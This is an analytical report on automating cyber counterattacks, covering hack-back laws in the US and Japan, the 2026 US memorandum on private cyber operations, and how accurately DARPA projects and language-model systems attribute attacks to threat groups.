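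Even without an elaborate deception, the attacking computer often belongs to someone innocent. Attackers commonly use botnets, networks of hijacked machines whose owners usually don't know they are taking part. Zetter warns that a counterattack on such machines could draw the United States into a conflict with the country where they are located. She writes that the Americans would need to know what they were attacking, and which services depended on it, before they fired. She gives the example of Microsoft, which had recently disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains while taking down two botnets. Microsoft had been able to plan that operation, but an automated counterattack launched within moments would leave far less opportunity to check what else it would disrupt.

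Blaze said nobody would build such a system without knowing that attackers send their traffic through innocent people's computers, "because that's how pretty much all attacks work". He added that this awareness did not make hacking back any less problematic.

He is surely right about the designers, but knowing that attackers use other people's machines isn't enough to identify who is behind a particular one. When traffic arrives from a computer in a Brazilian dentist's office, the software can attack that computer, try to trace the attacker behind it, or do nothing. Tracing may require cooperation from the dentist or his internet provider, or access that the NSA has obtained secretly, and it may fail. If nearly all attacks come through hijacked machines, and the designers program the software not to counterattack whenever a machine might be hijacked, it will hardly ever counterattack. The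 designers must therefore either accept attacks on bystanders or give up most automatic counterattacks.

### Watching everyone's traffic

Snowden also objected to the surveillance the system would need. He said the NSA would have to intercept all traffic flows to learn the difference between normal and malicious traffic. He considered this a violation, "for everyone, all the time", of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant. Zetter adds that the system would require sensors on the internet's backbone, the main lines that carry traffic between networks.

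This objection applies to blocking too. Blaze compared the scanning to Einstein 2 and Einstein 3, two government programmes whose sensors look for attacks on federal systems. He said it would be a concern if the government were secretly extending such a system to the whole country without public debate.

All that surveillance might not identify the attacker. Sensors on American lines can record every packet that the dentist's computer sends to the United States, but if the commands to attack came from a third country, the sensors may record none of them. The NSA also collects intelligence abroad and might find the commands there, but the evidence identifying the culprit would then come from a separate investigation, which may take far longer than the attack.

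### Who may order an American cyber operation

The American government has sped up approval of cyber operations since 2014, but the documented changes give more authority to officials, not to software. Barack Obama's administration set out the approval process in a 2012 directive. John Bolton, who became Donald Trump's national security adviser in 2018, found it "frozen solid".

Congress and Trump both acted that year. WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* reproduces a letter to Joe Biden, which explains that the 2018 defence law affirmed the defence secretary's authority to conduct military operations in cyberspace and provided authority to "conduct active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The law settles in advance which states the military may act against, but an officer facing a new intrusion still has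 to find out whether one of them is behind it.

Trump then issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* (2022). This is a form of pre-delegation.

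Accounts differ on how much freedom the memorandum gave the military. CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* reported that the memorandum let the Pentagon and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, authorize operations without White House approval. In CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*, Sean Plankey, a former official at both the White House and Cyber Command, called it a "common mistake" to think the Pentagon could act unilaterally and said the policy included checks and balances. Both accounts may be right if other agencies could object to a plan but the president did not have to approve it. Outsiders had little chance to judge, since even Congress waited more than 17 months for the documents, according to Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*.

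The best-known operation under NSPM-13 cut off internet access at a Russian "troll farm" in 2018. The organisation was already well known for spreading disinformation around the 2016 American election, so nobody had to identify it quickly.

Other countries' networks also caused problems when people made the decisions. American operations often run through privately owned equipment abroad, and the original memorandum largely prevented the State Department from informing the countries involved. According to The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware*, Biden's officials revised the memorandum in 2022 partly to avoid tension with those countries. The revised text required the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well in advance and gave other agencies a formal way to dispute them. Its record in Ukraine helped the Pentagon keep most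 of its powers, and one source told CyberScoop that moving faster there "really does help operations". The revised memorandum went to Biden in November 2022 for review before signing.

Trump's second administration has wanted to go further. *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported plans to re-examine NSPM-13 and perhaps to combine technical data on who is behind hacking campaigns more closely with the spy agencies' intercepts. That could improve attribution without automating any response. The strategy came out in March 2026, and *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) calls it a decisive turn toward offensive operations. It is unclear whether a new memorandum has replaced NSPM-13. In August 2026 the law firm Wiley still used it as the point of comparison in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber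 Enabled Crime*, a guide to Trump's order allowing private companies to take part in offensive operations. Even those companies need written approval before they act (*White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks*, Help Net Security, 2026).

### The 2026 argument for removing the human

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues that human approval is becoming too slow for cyber defence. AI can gather data and draft a response almost instantly, but the whole process runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An adversary who also lets machines decide will be faster by orders of magnitude.

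The main evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of security researchers that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and then a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028. These projections could be far off, but a defender who takes two weeks to approve a patch already leaves systems exposed well after attacks typically begin.

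This is a strong argument for installing patches automatically, and the essay's examples are patches and similar protective measures. AI tools now find a flaw, write a fix and send it to a human for review, and an attacker may get in while the fix is waiting. A faulty patch can crash the defender's own computers, but the defender can usually withdraw it. Defenders can do all of this without knowing who the attacker is. The clock doesn't measure how quickly anyone can identify an attacker, so it doesn't support automatic counterattacks.

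The writer rejects a blanket case for autonomy but considers cyber defence easier to automate than lethal force, because a failure means "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building". But a mistaken counterattack compromises someone else's network, and patients may die if that network belongs to a hospital.

| Defensive action | Is speed essential? | What must the defender identify? | Can the defender undo it? |
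|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one's own software | Often | The flaw | Usually |
| Blocking traffic or disconnecting one's own infected computer | Yes | The malicious traffic or the infected computer | Usually |
| Disabling a foreign computer during an attack | Only if blocking fails | The computer, its owner and what depends on it | Perhaps not |
| Retaliating against a state | Rarely | The state responsible | No |

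The essay also questions the value of human reviewers, since they lose most of the time the AI saved if they redo its work, and there is little point in having them if they don't. The writer concedes that reviewers still catch errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising. Reviewers can contribute more in attribution, because they may be able to obtain evidence that the software lacks. For example, an official can phone the government of the country where the attacking server is located, or ask whether a spy has reported anything.

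Disabling a foreign computer during an attack is the hardest case, because the defender may need both speed and a correct identification. Suppose 10,000 hijacked home computers flood an American power company with traffic and blocking fails. Counterattacking all of them would mean breaking into 10,000 innocent people's machines. Disabling the server that controls them would be better, but the defender has to find it first.

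If analysts had traced that server months earlier, along with its owner and everything else that ran on it, a president could authorize software to disable it as soon as the next attack began. People would have done the attribution slowly, and only the counterattack would be automatic. But attackers abandon servers and hosting companies rent them to new customers, so the software might disable a server that a clinic had since rented.

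## Laws on hacking back: who may act, and how sure they must be

Hacking back is when the victim of an intrusion responds by breaking into or disrupting someone else's computer. For private companies in the United States this is normally a crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 bars access to a computer without authorization and has no exception for victims. Lawmakers who want to let companies or police hack back have to state publicly who may do it and on what evidence, whereas spy agencies can keep their rules secret, as the NSA presumably would have done with MonsterMind.

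An American bill of 2017 would have left the decision to hack back mostly to the victim. A Japanese law of 2025 gives that decision to police officers and an independent commission, and an American presidential memorandum of 2026 gives it to two federal officials. None of the three sets a minimum probability that the target is the attacker.

### What the American bill would have allowed

Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, then an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2017. The bill would have changed the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in two ways.

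One change in the bill exempted beacons from the 1986 act. A beacon is a small program that a company hides in a file thieves are likely to want, such as a fake list of passwords. If a thief copies the file and opens it elsewhere, the program reports the address of that computer. The exemption applied as long as the beacon did not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the thief's computer or deliberately create a back door into it. CircleID's *The Hack Back Bill in Congress is Better Than You'd Expect* (2017) supported the bill but saw little point in this exemption, since harmless bait did not seem to be illegal anyway.

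A beacon automates a small part of attribution, but it identifies only the machine on which someone opened the file. Thieves often store stolen files on a hijacked server, and a thief who suspects a beacon could open the file on a rival's computer to frame the rival. The bill let companies use beacons without telling anyone. That seems reasonable, because a wrong address does little harm until somebody acts on it.

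The other change, which was controversial, gave victims of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" a defence against criminal charges if they broke into the attacker's computer. They could do so to find out who was responsible and tell the authorities, to disrupt the continuing intrusion, or to watch the attacker and improve their own defences. But they could enter the computer only "to gather information in order to" do these things, and this wording leaves it doubtful whether they could switch anything off.

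FCW's *Congressman files new 'hack back' bill* (2017) reported that an earlier draft let victims recover or destroy data. The bill that reached Congress still implied that they could delete their own stolen files, since it prohibited only destroying other people's information. It also withheld the defence from anyone who recklessly caused injury or financial loss, threatened public health or safety, or affected certain government computers.

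Before acting, the victim had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, but did not need the FBI's approval. The notice had to name the intended target and describe the breach, the plan for preserving evidence and the precautions for protecting other people's computers. Eichensehr, a law professor, pointed out that the October 2017 version added a voluntary procedure for submitting plans to the FBI for comment in advance. The FBI could decide which requests to deal with first.

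### "A high degree of confidence"

The bill's standard of certainty was in its findings, the opening part in which Congress explains why it is passing a law. According to the findings, only "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution" should use these techniques, and they should take extreme care to avoid harming intermediary computers or starting a cycle of escalation. Judges may consult findings when the rest of a law is unclear, but findings do not normally impose duties.

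The binding sections set no threshold of confidence and did not define a qualified defender. A company had to tell the FBI whom it planned to target but not why it believed the target was the attacker, though the FBI could have asked. Even a high threshold would have allowed a fair number of mistakes. If 1,000 companies a year each hacked back once with 95 per cent confidence in their target, and that confidence was well calibrated, about 50 would break into the wrong computer.

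The main legal protection against such mistakes was the definition of the target. The defence covered access to the computer of "the attacker", meaning the person or entity that was the source of the intrusion. A company that entered an innocent person's computer might therefore have had no defence, however careful it had been. The bill did not settle the question, though, and a court might instead have excused an honest mistake.

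Its rules on intermediaries were more lenient. An intermediary computer was one that the attacker used to launch the attack or hide its origin but did not own or primarily control. A victim could carry out the reconnaissance on it needed to trace the attack, but could not "intentionally" gain intrusive or remote access to it. A company that mistook a dentist's hijacked computer for the attacker's own would not have intended to access an intermediary. If the attacker had taken over the machine completely, the company could even argue that he had primary control of it, so it was not an intermediary. A hospital's computer would have been better protected, because the exclusion for threats to public health did not depend on intent.

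The company could still have had to pay for its mistake. The bill expressly preserved the right of "a United States person or entity" to sue over an active defence measure, but it did not mention foreigners. It could not protect the company from prosecution abroad, and its findings contained only a warning to be careful about other countries' laws. So an American dentist would have had a clear right to sue for compensation, while a Brazilian one would have had to sue in an American court without that express right, or persuade a prosecutor at home to bring a case.

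### Why people wanted it, and why it failed

Graves tried again with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), which left the binding text essentially unchanged. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) predicted that the bill would probably not advance, because none of its supporters sat on the Judiciary Committee, which had to consider it first. Both versions died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB4036* (2017) and *US HB3270* (2019).

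The supporters' best argument was that the state was failing the victims. According to the two bills' findings, the Department of Justice prosecuted only 153 computer fraud cases in 2015 and 165 in 2017. Graves told The Washington Times (2019) that "the status quo is unacceptable." A government that cannot catch the thieves has a weak case for forbidding victims even to look for them. The victims also have the logs and a strong motive to study them, and a company that could read the attacker's server might give the FBI a name within hours.

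That argument supports investigating attackers more than it supports disrupting them. Prosecutions are rare partly because many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them, and breaking into their computers doesn't change this. An attacker who loses a server can rent another the same day.

FCW reported that many officials and experts sympathised with the bill's aim but argued against it. One reason to agree with them is that a victim is a poor judge of its own case, because it is angry and has only its own logs, which it cannot compare with what spy agencies have intercepted. Another is that a foreign government may not be able to tell a break-in by an American company from one by the American state. The US government would find it hard to claim ignorance after the FBI had acknowledged a notice naming the target.

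Companies also had a lawful alternative in the courts. Microsoft used civil lawsuits to take down the Rustock botnet in 2011, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026). Microsoft's takedown of another botnet, Citadel, drew criticism in 2013 for the damage to innocent third parties. Going to court means that someone other than the victim examines the evidence before the takedown, though it did not prevent that damage.

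### Japan: disabling the machine without naming the culprit

Japan has given only the state the power to disable attackers' computers. On 16 May 2025, parliament passed two acts on active cyber defence, meaning measures against an attacker that go beyond protecting one's own network. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) explains that the first act covers reporting, communications data and oversight, while the second amends the laws on the police and the armed forces so that both can enter and neutralise computers used in attacks.

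According to an official outline from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the knowledge and skills needed to act against cyberattacks. A designated officer must first find traffic that is known or suspected to be part of a cyberattack. The need to act must also be urgent, because leaving the traffic alone could lead to serious harm to life, health or property. The officer may then order whoever runs the sending computer to take the measures normally necessary to prevent the harm, or take them directly over the network.

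Under this test, the officer only has to suspect a machine, not know who the attacker is. The low standard makes some sense because the aim is to stop an attack, not to punish anyone. Japanese officials call the action "rendering harmless", and Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026) gives deleting malicious programs as an example.

Acting against a clinic's hijacked server would have been a mistake under the American bill, which treated the server as an intermediary that the victim was supposed to leave alone. In Japan the server is a legitimate target, because the traffic does come from it. The clinic's main protection is the rule that officers may take only the measures normally necessary. That rule would presumably allow them to delete one malicious program but not to shut down the whole server.

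The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* (2026) describes how Japan decides whether to neutralise an attacker's server. The government learns of an attack, or a company such as a power plant operator reports that one is imminent. Officials then discuss whether to act, and may take the question to the National Security Council. The Japan Active Cyber Defence Oversight Commission, an independent body led by a former head of the Sapporo High Court, gives final permission. According to Jiji Press, the police handle most attacks, including those by hacker groups, and the armed forces join them when an attack is serious enough to affect national security.

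The commission is not a court, and Japan Press Weekly objected that the police can enter servers without a warrant. In urgent cases, the police can also act first and notify the commission afterwards. This exception may matter more than the requirement for prior approval, because the police can use the power only when the need is urgent, so they will often have a plausible reason to skip approval. For example, if detection software predicts that a power station will fail in four minutes, an officer has no time to ask a retired judge for approval.

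Japan's legislation requires automation in one place. According to a Cabinet Secretariat overview of the bills, software will sort the communications data that the government collects, and an independent body will review the collection beforehand and inspect it afterwards. Automated sorting protects privacy to some extent, because officials need not read what the software discards. Japan therefore plans to have officers decide what to do about any suspicious traffic the software finds.

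Writing the officer's decision into software would be difficult. *規制の事前評価書* (2025), the Japanese National Police Agency's official assessment of the new power, used a simplified procedure meant for rules whose effects nobody can specify in advance, such as those that apply after a disaster. It explained that who would receive orders and what the orders would require would vary greatly with the scale and type of attack. A programmer would struggle to list cases that the police could not list beforehand.

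The power to neutralise servers took effect on 1 October 2026. The provisions on collecting communications data need not take effect until 23 November 2027, so for about a year the police will find their targets mainly through reports from companies and foreign governments, and through their own investigations. Recorded Future notes that 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic observed in Japan came from foreign addresses, so most targets will be in other countries. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* raises concerns about oversight, civil liberties and international repercussions.

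Ziegler's *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (2026) reported in late October that Japan's government intended to use its new power to disable computers used in a growing number of attacks. On 6 November the government announced emergency measures after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). It is unclear whether the police have disabled a server yet.

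### American privateers and contractors

Some American legislators have revived the idea of letters of marque, which were government licences for private ships to attack enemy vessels. The United States last issued one in the War of 1812. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed letting the president issue them against foreign "scam farms", compounds from which workers defraud people by phone and online. Combs (2026) writes in *Modern-day privateers* that many of these workers are forced labourers. An investigator who traced a scam to the person carrying it out might therefore find someone held captive.

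Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett followed with the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the president would identify the foreign people or groups responsible for cyberattacks or sponsoring them. Licensed hackers could then seize their assets and keep a percentage. The government would make the attribution, but the hackers would have to work out which accounts and servers belonged to the culprit, and they would earn nothing if they decided that a valuable target belonged to someone else. The bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Neither proposal appears to have advanced since.

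The White House instead promised, in its cyber strategy of March 2026, to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain Cyber Operations*, 2026). As IR Global pointed out, a strategy document cannot amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so companies gained no new right to hack.

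The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 12 August, also left the act unchanged. It set up a programme in which vetted companies can spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems on behalf of the government. One director from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security must consult each other, review each proposed operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

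A company that goes beyond what they approved must stop, limit the damage and report what happened. The memorandum gives three examples of going beyond approval, all involving Americans or computers in the United States.

It lets companies act only against groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. But the government assumes that a foreign group meets this condition unless there is "clear intelligence" that it does not. Lack of evidence about a group's sponsor therefore makes it easier to act against the group.

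Suppose that a ransomware gang works mostly for itself but sometimes for a foreign spy agency. It isn't wholly under that government's direction, so it is a lawful target even if American officials know about its work for the agency. The agency may see an operation against the gang as an American attack on its own people, and the US government would find it hard to deny responsibility for an operation that its officials had approved in writing. The programme provides for checks with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies, and for a further procedure to ensure that companies attack only criminal groups. Part of this is in a classified annex, and any threshold of confidence may be there too.

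Liability is also unsettled. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) explains that the 1986 act exempts lawful activity by law enforcement agencies, but that it is unclear how far this covers a company working for one. Someone harmed by an operation might therefore be able to sue the company. An American contract would not bind foreign courts. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) gives a similar warning. The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it would forfeit for breaking its contract, but the memorandum does not set this money aside for victims.

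The security executive Chris Wysopal does not want to take part in the programme because a company could take down a hospital's servers by mistake, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026), which draws on NPR's reporting. WRVO's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) quotes Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon official, who expects the companies to be better at surveillance than at disruption. Surveillance would also be safer, since a company that spies on the wrong server can withdraw without damaging it.

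CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) criticizes the memo for lacking details that would "make or break the effort". The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, including standard templates for identifying targets. No procedures appear to be public.

### Could software meet the conditions?

| | American bill, 2017 and 2019 | Japanese police power, 2025 | American memorandum, 2026 |
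|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Persistent intrusion; "high degree of confidence" only in the findings | Suspicious traffic and an urgent risk of serious harm | No published threshold; group presumed not to be run by a state |
| Prior approval | None; the FBI acknowledges a notice | Oversight commission, except in urgent cases | Written approval of each operation by federal officials |
| Permitted action | Entering the attacker's computer to gather information, perhaps to disrupt | Measures normally necessary to prevent the harm | Spying, disruption or destruction, short of likely death, serious injury or use of force |
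| Liability for a mistake | The company; Americans keep the right to sue | Presumably the state, if officers acted unlawfully | Unsettled in the United States; possible prosecution or lawsuits abroad |
| Could software act alone? | Perhaps | No | No |

The American bill would have been the easiest to automate, even though it had the strongest language about confidence. Software could detect a persistent intrusion, fill in the notice, send it to the FBI and wait for a reply. The bill did not require a human at the company to decide to act, or a human at the FBI to read the notice before acknowledging it. If the FBI had set up automatic replies to cope with the volume of notices, a program could have gone from detecting an intrusion to breaking into a foreign computer within seconds. Graves and Sinema probably never imagined this. A company that tried it would have risked ruinous lawsuits,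 but that risk would deter a company only if it considered the risk before acting.

Japan requires a designated officer to judge the traffic and the urgency. In practice, software may supply both judgments, but an officer still has to adopt them. The commission can ask questions if the police have time to consult it. Urgent cases will be the difficult ones, because the officer may know little beyond the software's output.

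The American memorandum keeps humans in the loop for every operation, but it also requires the programme to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". Companies could use software to find targets and write proposals much faster than two directors can read them. If 100 proposals arrived in an eight-hour day, each director would have less than five minutes per proposal.

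The presumption about foreign groups would make this worse. Software satisfies the published test if it searches for evidence of state control and finds none, even if it had no access to the files containing the evidence. A company's program will not have access to the secret intercepts that link a gang to a spy agency, so it would classify the gang as purely criminal. The directors would have to get the intelligence agencies to check before signing, and five minutes is too short for that.

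## How well machines name an attacker: DARPA's programme and the tests of 2025 and 2026

In April 2016 DARPA invited companies and universities to bid for work on Enhanced Attribution, a programme to identify hackers with software. The programme had numerical targets for accuracy. Academic and company researchers have since published tests of similar software, which does fairly well when the attacker belongs to a known group and behaves as usual, but much worse when the group is missing from its training data. AI agents may also make it easier for one attacker to imitate another.

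### DARPA's plan

In *Enhanced Attribution*, a DARPA briefing for bidders, Keromytis (2016) rated security firms' attributions as easy to share but inaccurate, and the government's as accurate but hard to share. He rated both as slow and small in scale. Firms mostly see what attackers do on their customers' networks, while spy agencies may also have access to the attackers' own computers. DARPA wanted to combine the two kinds of information.

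His example was a 2014 campaign that used a flaw in Microsoft software to attack visitors to the websites of a French aerospace association and an American veterans' organisation. CrowdStrike attributed it to a group it called Aurora Panda, and Symantec to one it called Hidden Lynx. Raytheon named two more, DeputyDog and EphemeralHydra. The three firms linked the campaign to four sets of intrusions because each relied on different evidence. Firms invent their own names, so some of the four may have covered the same people, but a program can't assume that.

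One of the programme's three technical parts was activity tracking. Bidders would write software to run on the attackers' own devices, such as desktops, phones and captured control servers. The software would recognise people by how they typed or moved a mouse, and link their online personas to real identities. Bidders could assume that someone else would install it.

Data fusion would combine these observations with intercepted communications, data from network sensors and logs from victims' computers. Once the software had monitored a hacker at work, it could learn what traces he left on a victim's network, and then recognise him in cases where nobody was monitoring his computer. The data would be hard to combine because it would arrive out of order and one trace could fit several people.

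The remaining part, validation and enrichment, would look for attackers' mistakes, such as weak passwords or a reused server, and produce an explanation the government could publish. Keromytis gave the example of a hacker known as UglyGorilla, whom investigators had identified as Wang Dong. Their evidence included domain registrations, passwords, social media and a Chinese army alumni website.

The published explanation could differ from the evidence that led to the attribution, since that evidence might be secret. But software that has identified the wrong attacker can search a great deal of public data for details that fit, and will probably find some. A convincing explanation is therefore not an independent check on the attribution.

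DARPA planned three phases of 18 months each, with higher targets in each phase:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of operator profiles and activity | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Precision of reconstruction from fused data | 35% | 50% | 75% |
| Completeness of enrichment | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Precision normally means the share of a program's answers that are right. If an attribution needed both a correct profile and a correct reconstruction, and errors in the two were independent, software that met the final targets of the four-and-a-half-year programme would be right about 68 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.75). This is only a rough guide, because the errors would not be independent.

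Whether 68 per cent is good enough depends on the response. Keromytis listed sanctions, naming and shaming, selective revelation, mass disclosure, law enforcement and "cyber effects", a military term for operations that disrupt or damage computer systems. The police can start an investigation with much weaker evidence than that. An attack on someone's computers needs much stronger evidence, and it was the only response on the list that might be worth carrying out within minutes. The briefing did not propose letting software choose among the responses.

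### Rhamnousia

Georgia Tech won a $17.3 million Defense Department contract for Rhamnousia, a project of the same length and with much the same purpose. According to Georgia Tech's *$17 Million Contract Will Help Establish Science of Cyber Attribution*, attribution was then largely manual and took skilled investigators weeks or months. Rhamnousia would use machine learning to identify groups by their methods and consistent errors, but would not point directly to individuals.

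The researchers hoped to combine attribution with intrusion detection so that victims could cut attackers off more quickly. Knowing who the attacker is may also help a victim decide what to protect. Manos Antonakakis, who led the project, said businesses would want to know whether they faced an ordinary criminal or a group with ties to a government or a competitor.

The contract later grew to $25.3 million. Georgia Tech's *Faster Detection, Cleanup of Network Infections are Goals of $12.8 Million Project* mentions the "early success" of Rhamnousia but gives no accuracy figures. It announces a further project by the same team, this time funded by DARPA, to detect infections within 24 hours and speed up the clean-up, which is a more modest goal than naming the attacker.

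### From a malicious file to a state

Suppose a ministry finds a malicious file on one of its servers. Attribution software first extracts data it can compare, such as code fragments, text and the program's compilation date. It then adds the servers and domain names the file contacted and the details their owners gave when registering them.

The software also adds the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the habits analysts use as evidence of identity. Most analysts describe these with ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue gives each technique a code, such as T1110 for guessing passwords, and lists the techniques each known group has used.

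Next, the software compares all of this with earlier intrusions that analysts have attributed. A classifier learns from those examples which features distinguish one group from another. A language model can instead look up similar reports and reason from them. Either may produce a ranking of threat groups. A threat group is a set of intrusions that analysts believe one team carried out, so the grouping is partly a guess.

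Once the software has identified a group, it looks up the state that analysts suspect of sponsoring it. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, but it relies on a separate inference. The evidence for that inference may be an informer, an intercepted order or a name on a military alumni website, none of which is in the malicious file. If analysts are wrong about the sponsor, the software will blame the wrong state for every intrusion by that group, however well it recognises the group's work.

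Correctly linking an attack to a group may not settle who ordered it. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes APT41 as a group that the Chinese state sponsors but that also runs operations for money. (APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker.) Recognising APT41 on a hospital's network doesn't establish whether the Chinese government wanted the hospital attacked or a few hackers wanted a ransom.

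### AURA's thirty cases

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system of several AI agents that names the group likely to be behind an attack and explains why. The agents clarify an analyst's question, search a library of 2,199 threat reports for similar cases and discard results that seem irrelevant before naming a group. For the test, GPT-4o extracted the techniques, malware, tools, dates and addresses from 30 other reports. Those reports were more recent than the models' training data, and the researchers turned off web search so that the system couldn't look up the answer.

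With GPT-4o making the final choice, AURA named the right group in 19 of 30 cases (63 per cent) and the right country in 87 per cent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 53 and 83 per cent. Even if the 30 reports were a random sample of attacks, GPT-4o's true rate for naming the group could plausibly lie between about 46 and 78 per cent. The two models' scores for the country differ by a single case.

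The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if any of three attempts was right. Three attempts may be useful to an analyst looking for leads, but a government that lets software launch a counterattack would have to rely on one answer.

Countries are easier to name than groups partly because there are fewer of them. MITRE lists more than 150 groups, but only a few governments sponsor most of the well-known ones. A system that confuses two groups from the same country also still names the right country. In two cases that Rani and Shukla describe, AURA mistook APT28 for APT29, both of which analysts link to Russia, and the Lazarus Group for Kimsuky, both linked to North Korea. Such mistakes would matter to someone choosing which server to disable, though perhaps not much to a diplomat writing a protest.

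A more serious weakness, visible in AURA's explanations, is that the system relies partly on who the victims are, and an impostor can choose the same victims. AURA chose Kimsuky because the attackers had targeted South Korea and imitated a South Korean email provider. In another case it correctly identified APT36, which analysts link to Pakistan, partly because the victims were Indian government and military bodies. This reasoning is sensible most of the time, since Pakistan does spy on India, but it also means that anyone who wants to frame Pakistan can make that attribution more likely by attacking Indian ministries. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when a third party has the most to gain from framing a state that is already under suspicion.

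### How well models read the evidence

AURA's success also depended on GPT-4o extracting the evidence correctly, and other work casts doubt on its ability to do so. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. In one task, the models read articles about attacks and listed the techniques used, and the researchers compared these lists with 1,565 techniques that experts had labelled. The tests did not include naming an unknown attacker.

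Only 28 per cent of the techniques GPT-4o listed were right, and it found 23 per cent of those on the experts' list. OpenAI's o3-mini was right more often, at 35 per cent, but found even fewer of the experts' techniques. In one case a model mistook an ordinary software version number for the fingerprint of a malicious file. If GPT-4o was equally bad at listing techniques for AURA, AURA's correct answers probably depended more on the names of the malware and the choice of victims than on the attackers' techniques.

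The models were also better at explaining how an attack had worked than at describing who was behind it. On a five-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4o scored 3.5 for the cause of an attack and 1.5 for the attacker. The gap was smaller for o3-mini, which scored 4.6 and 3.7. Chen and colleagues therefore have human experts correct their own system's drafts, and check technical details against outside databases.

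Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested newer models than GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 linked evidence to the right attacker 89 per cent of the time and attributed campaigns correctly 71 per cent of the time. Some of the tasks came from multiple-choice questions that the researchers had rewritten as realistic scenarios, so real investigations may be harder.

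GPT-5 was also the best of the 15 models at detecting false flags, but its F1 score was only 0.68 out of 1. F1 reflects both missed false flags and mistaken warnings. If GPT-5 made both errors at the same rate, it missed about a third of the false flags, and about a third of its warnings were mistaken. No model built for cybersecurity scored above 0.59.

Today's models may well do better, because many of these errors were errors of reasoning, but others came from the evidence. Meng and colleagues found that addresses and files that attackers had deliberately reused misled models, as did contradictory reports. When sources disagreed about one incident, a security agent linked it to two different groups. A more capable model might notice the contradiction, but that alone wouldn't show which report is right.

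### Attackers the software has never seen

An ordinary classifier has to choose from the groups in its training data, so it will attribute a new group's attack to one of those groups. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, measured how much this reduces precision, using about 3,600 malicious files from 12 groups. With every group in the training data, their best ordinary classifier had a precision of 91 per cent. When they removed one group at a time from training but left its files in the test, average precision fell to 78 per cent.

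The worst case was the Gorgon Group, which MITRE describes as probably based in Pakistan. When the researchers left it out of the training data, precision fell to 54 per cent. The classifier assigned many of the group's 193 test files to APT28 or APT29, so a state that relied on those results would have blamed Russia.

Williams and colleagues wanted software that could leave a file unattributed. They trained separate classifiers for each group, which only had to decide whether a file came from that group. The software checked the most reliable classifiers first and accepted the first match. If no classifier found a match, the file stayed unattributed. The most cautious version left an average of 88 per cent of the files from missing groups unattributed, but it also failed to attribute about a fifth of the files from known groups.

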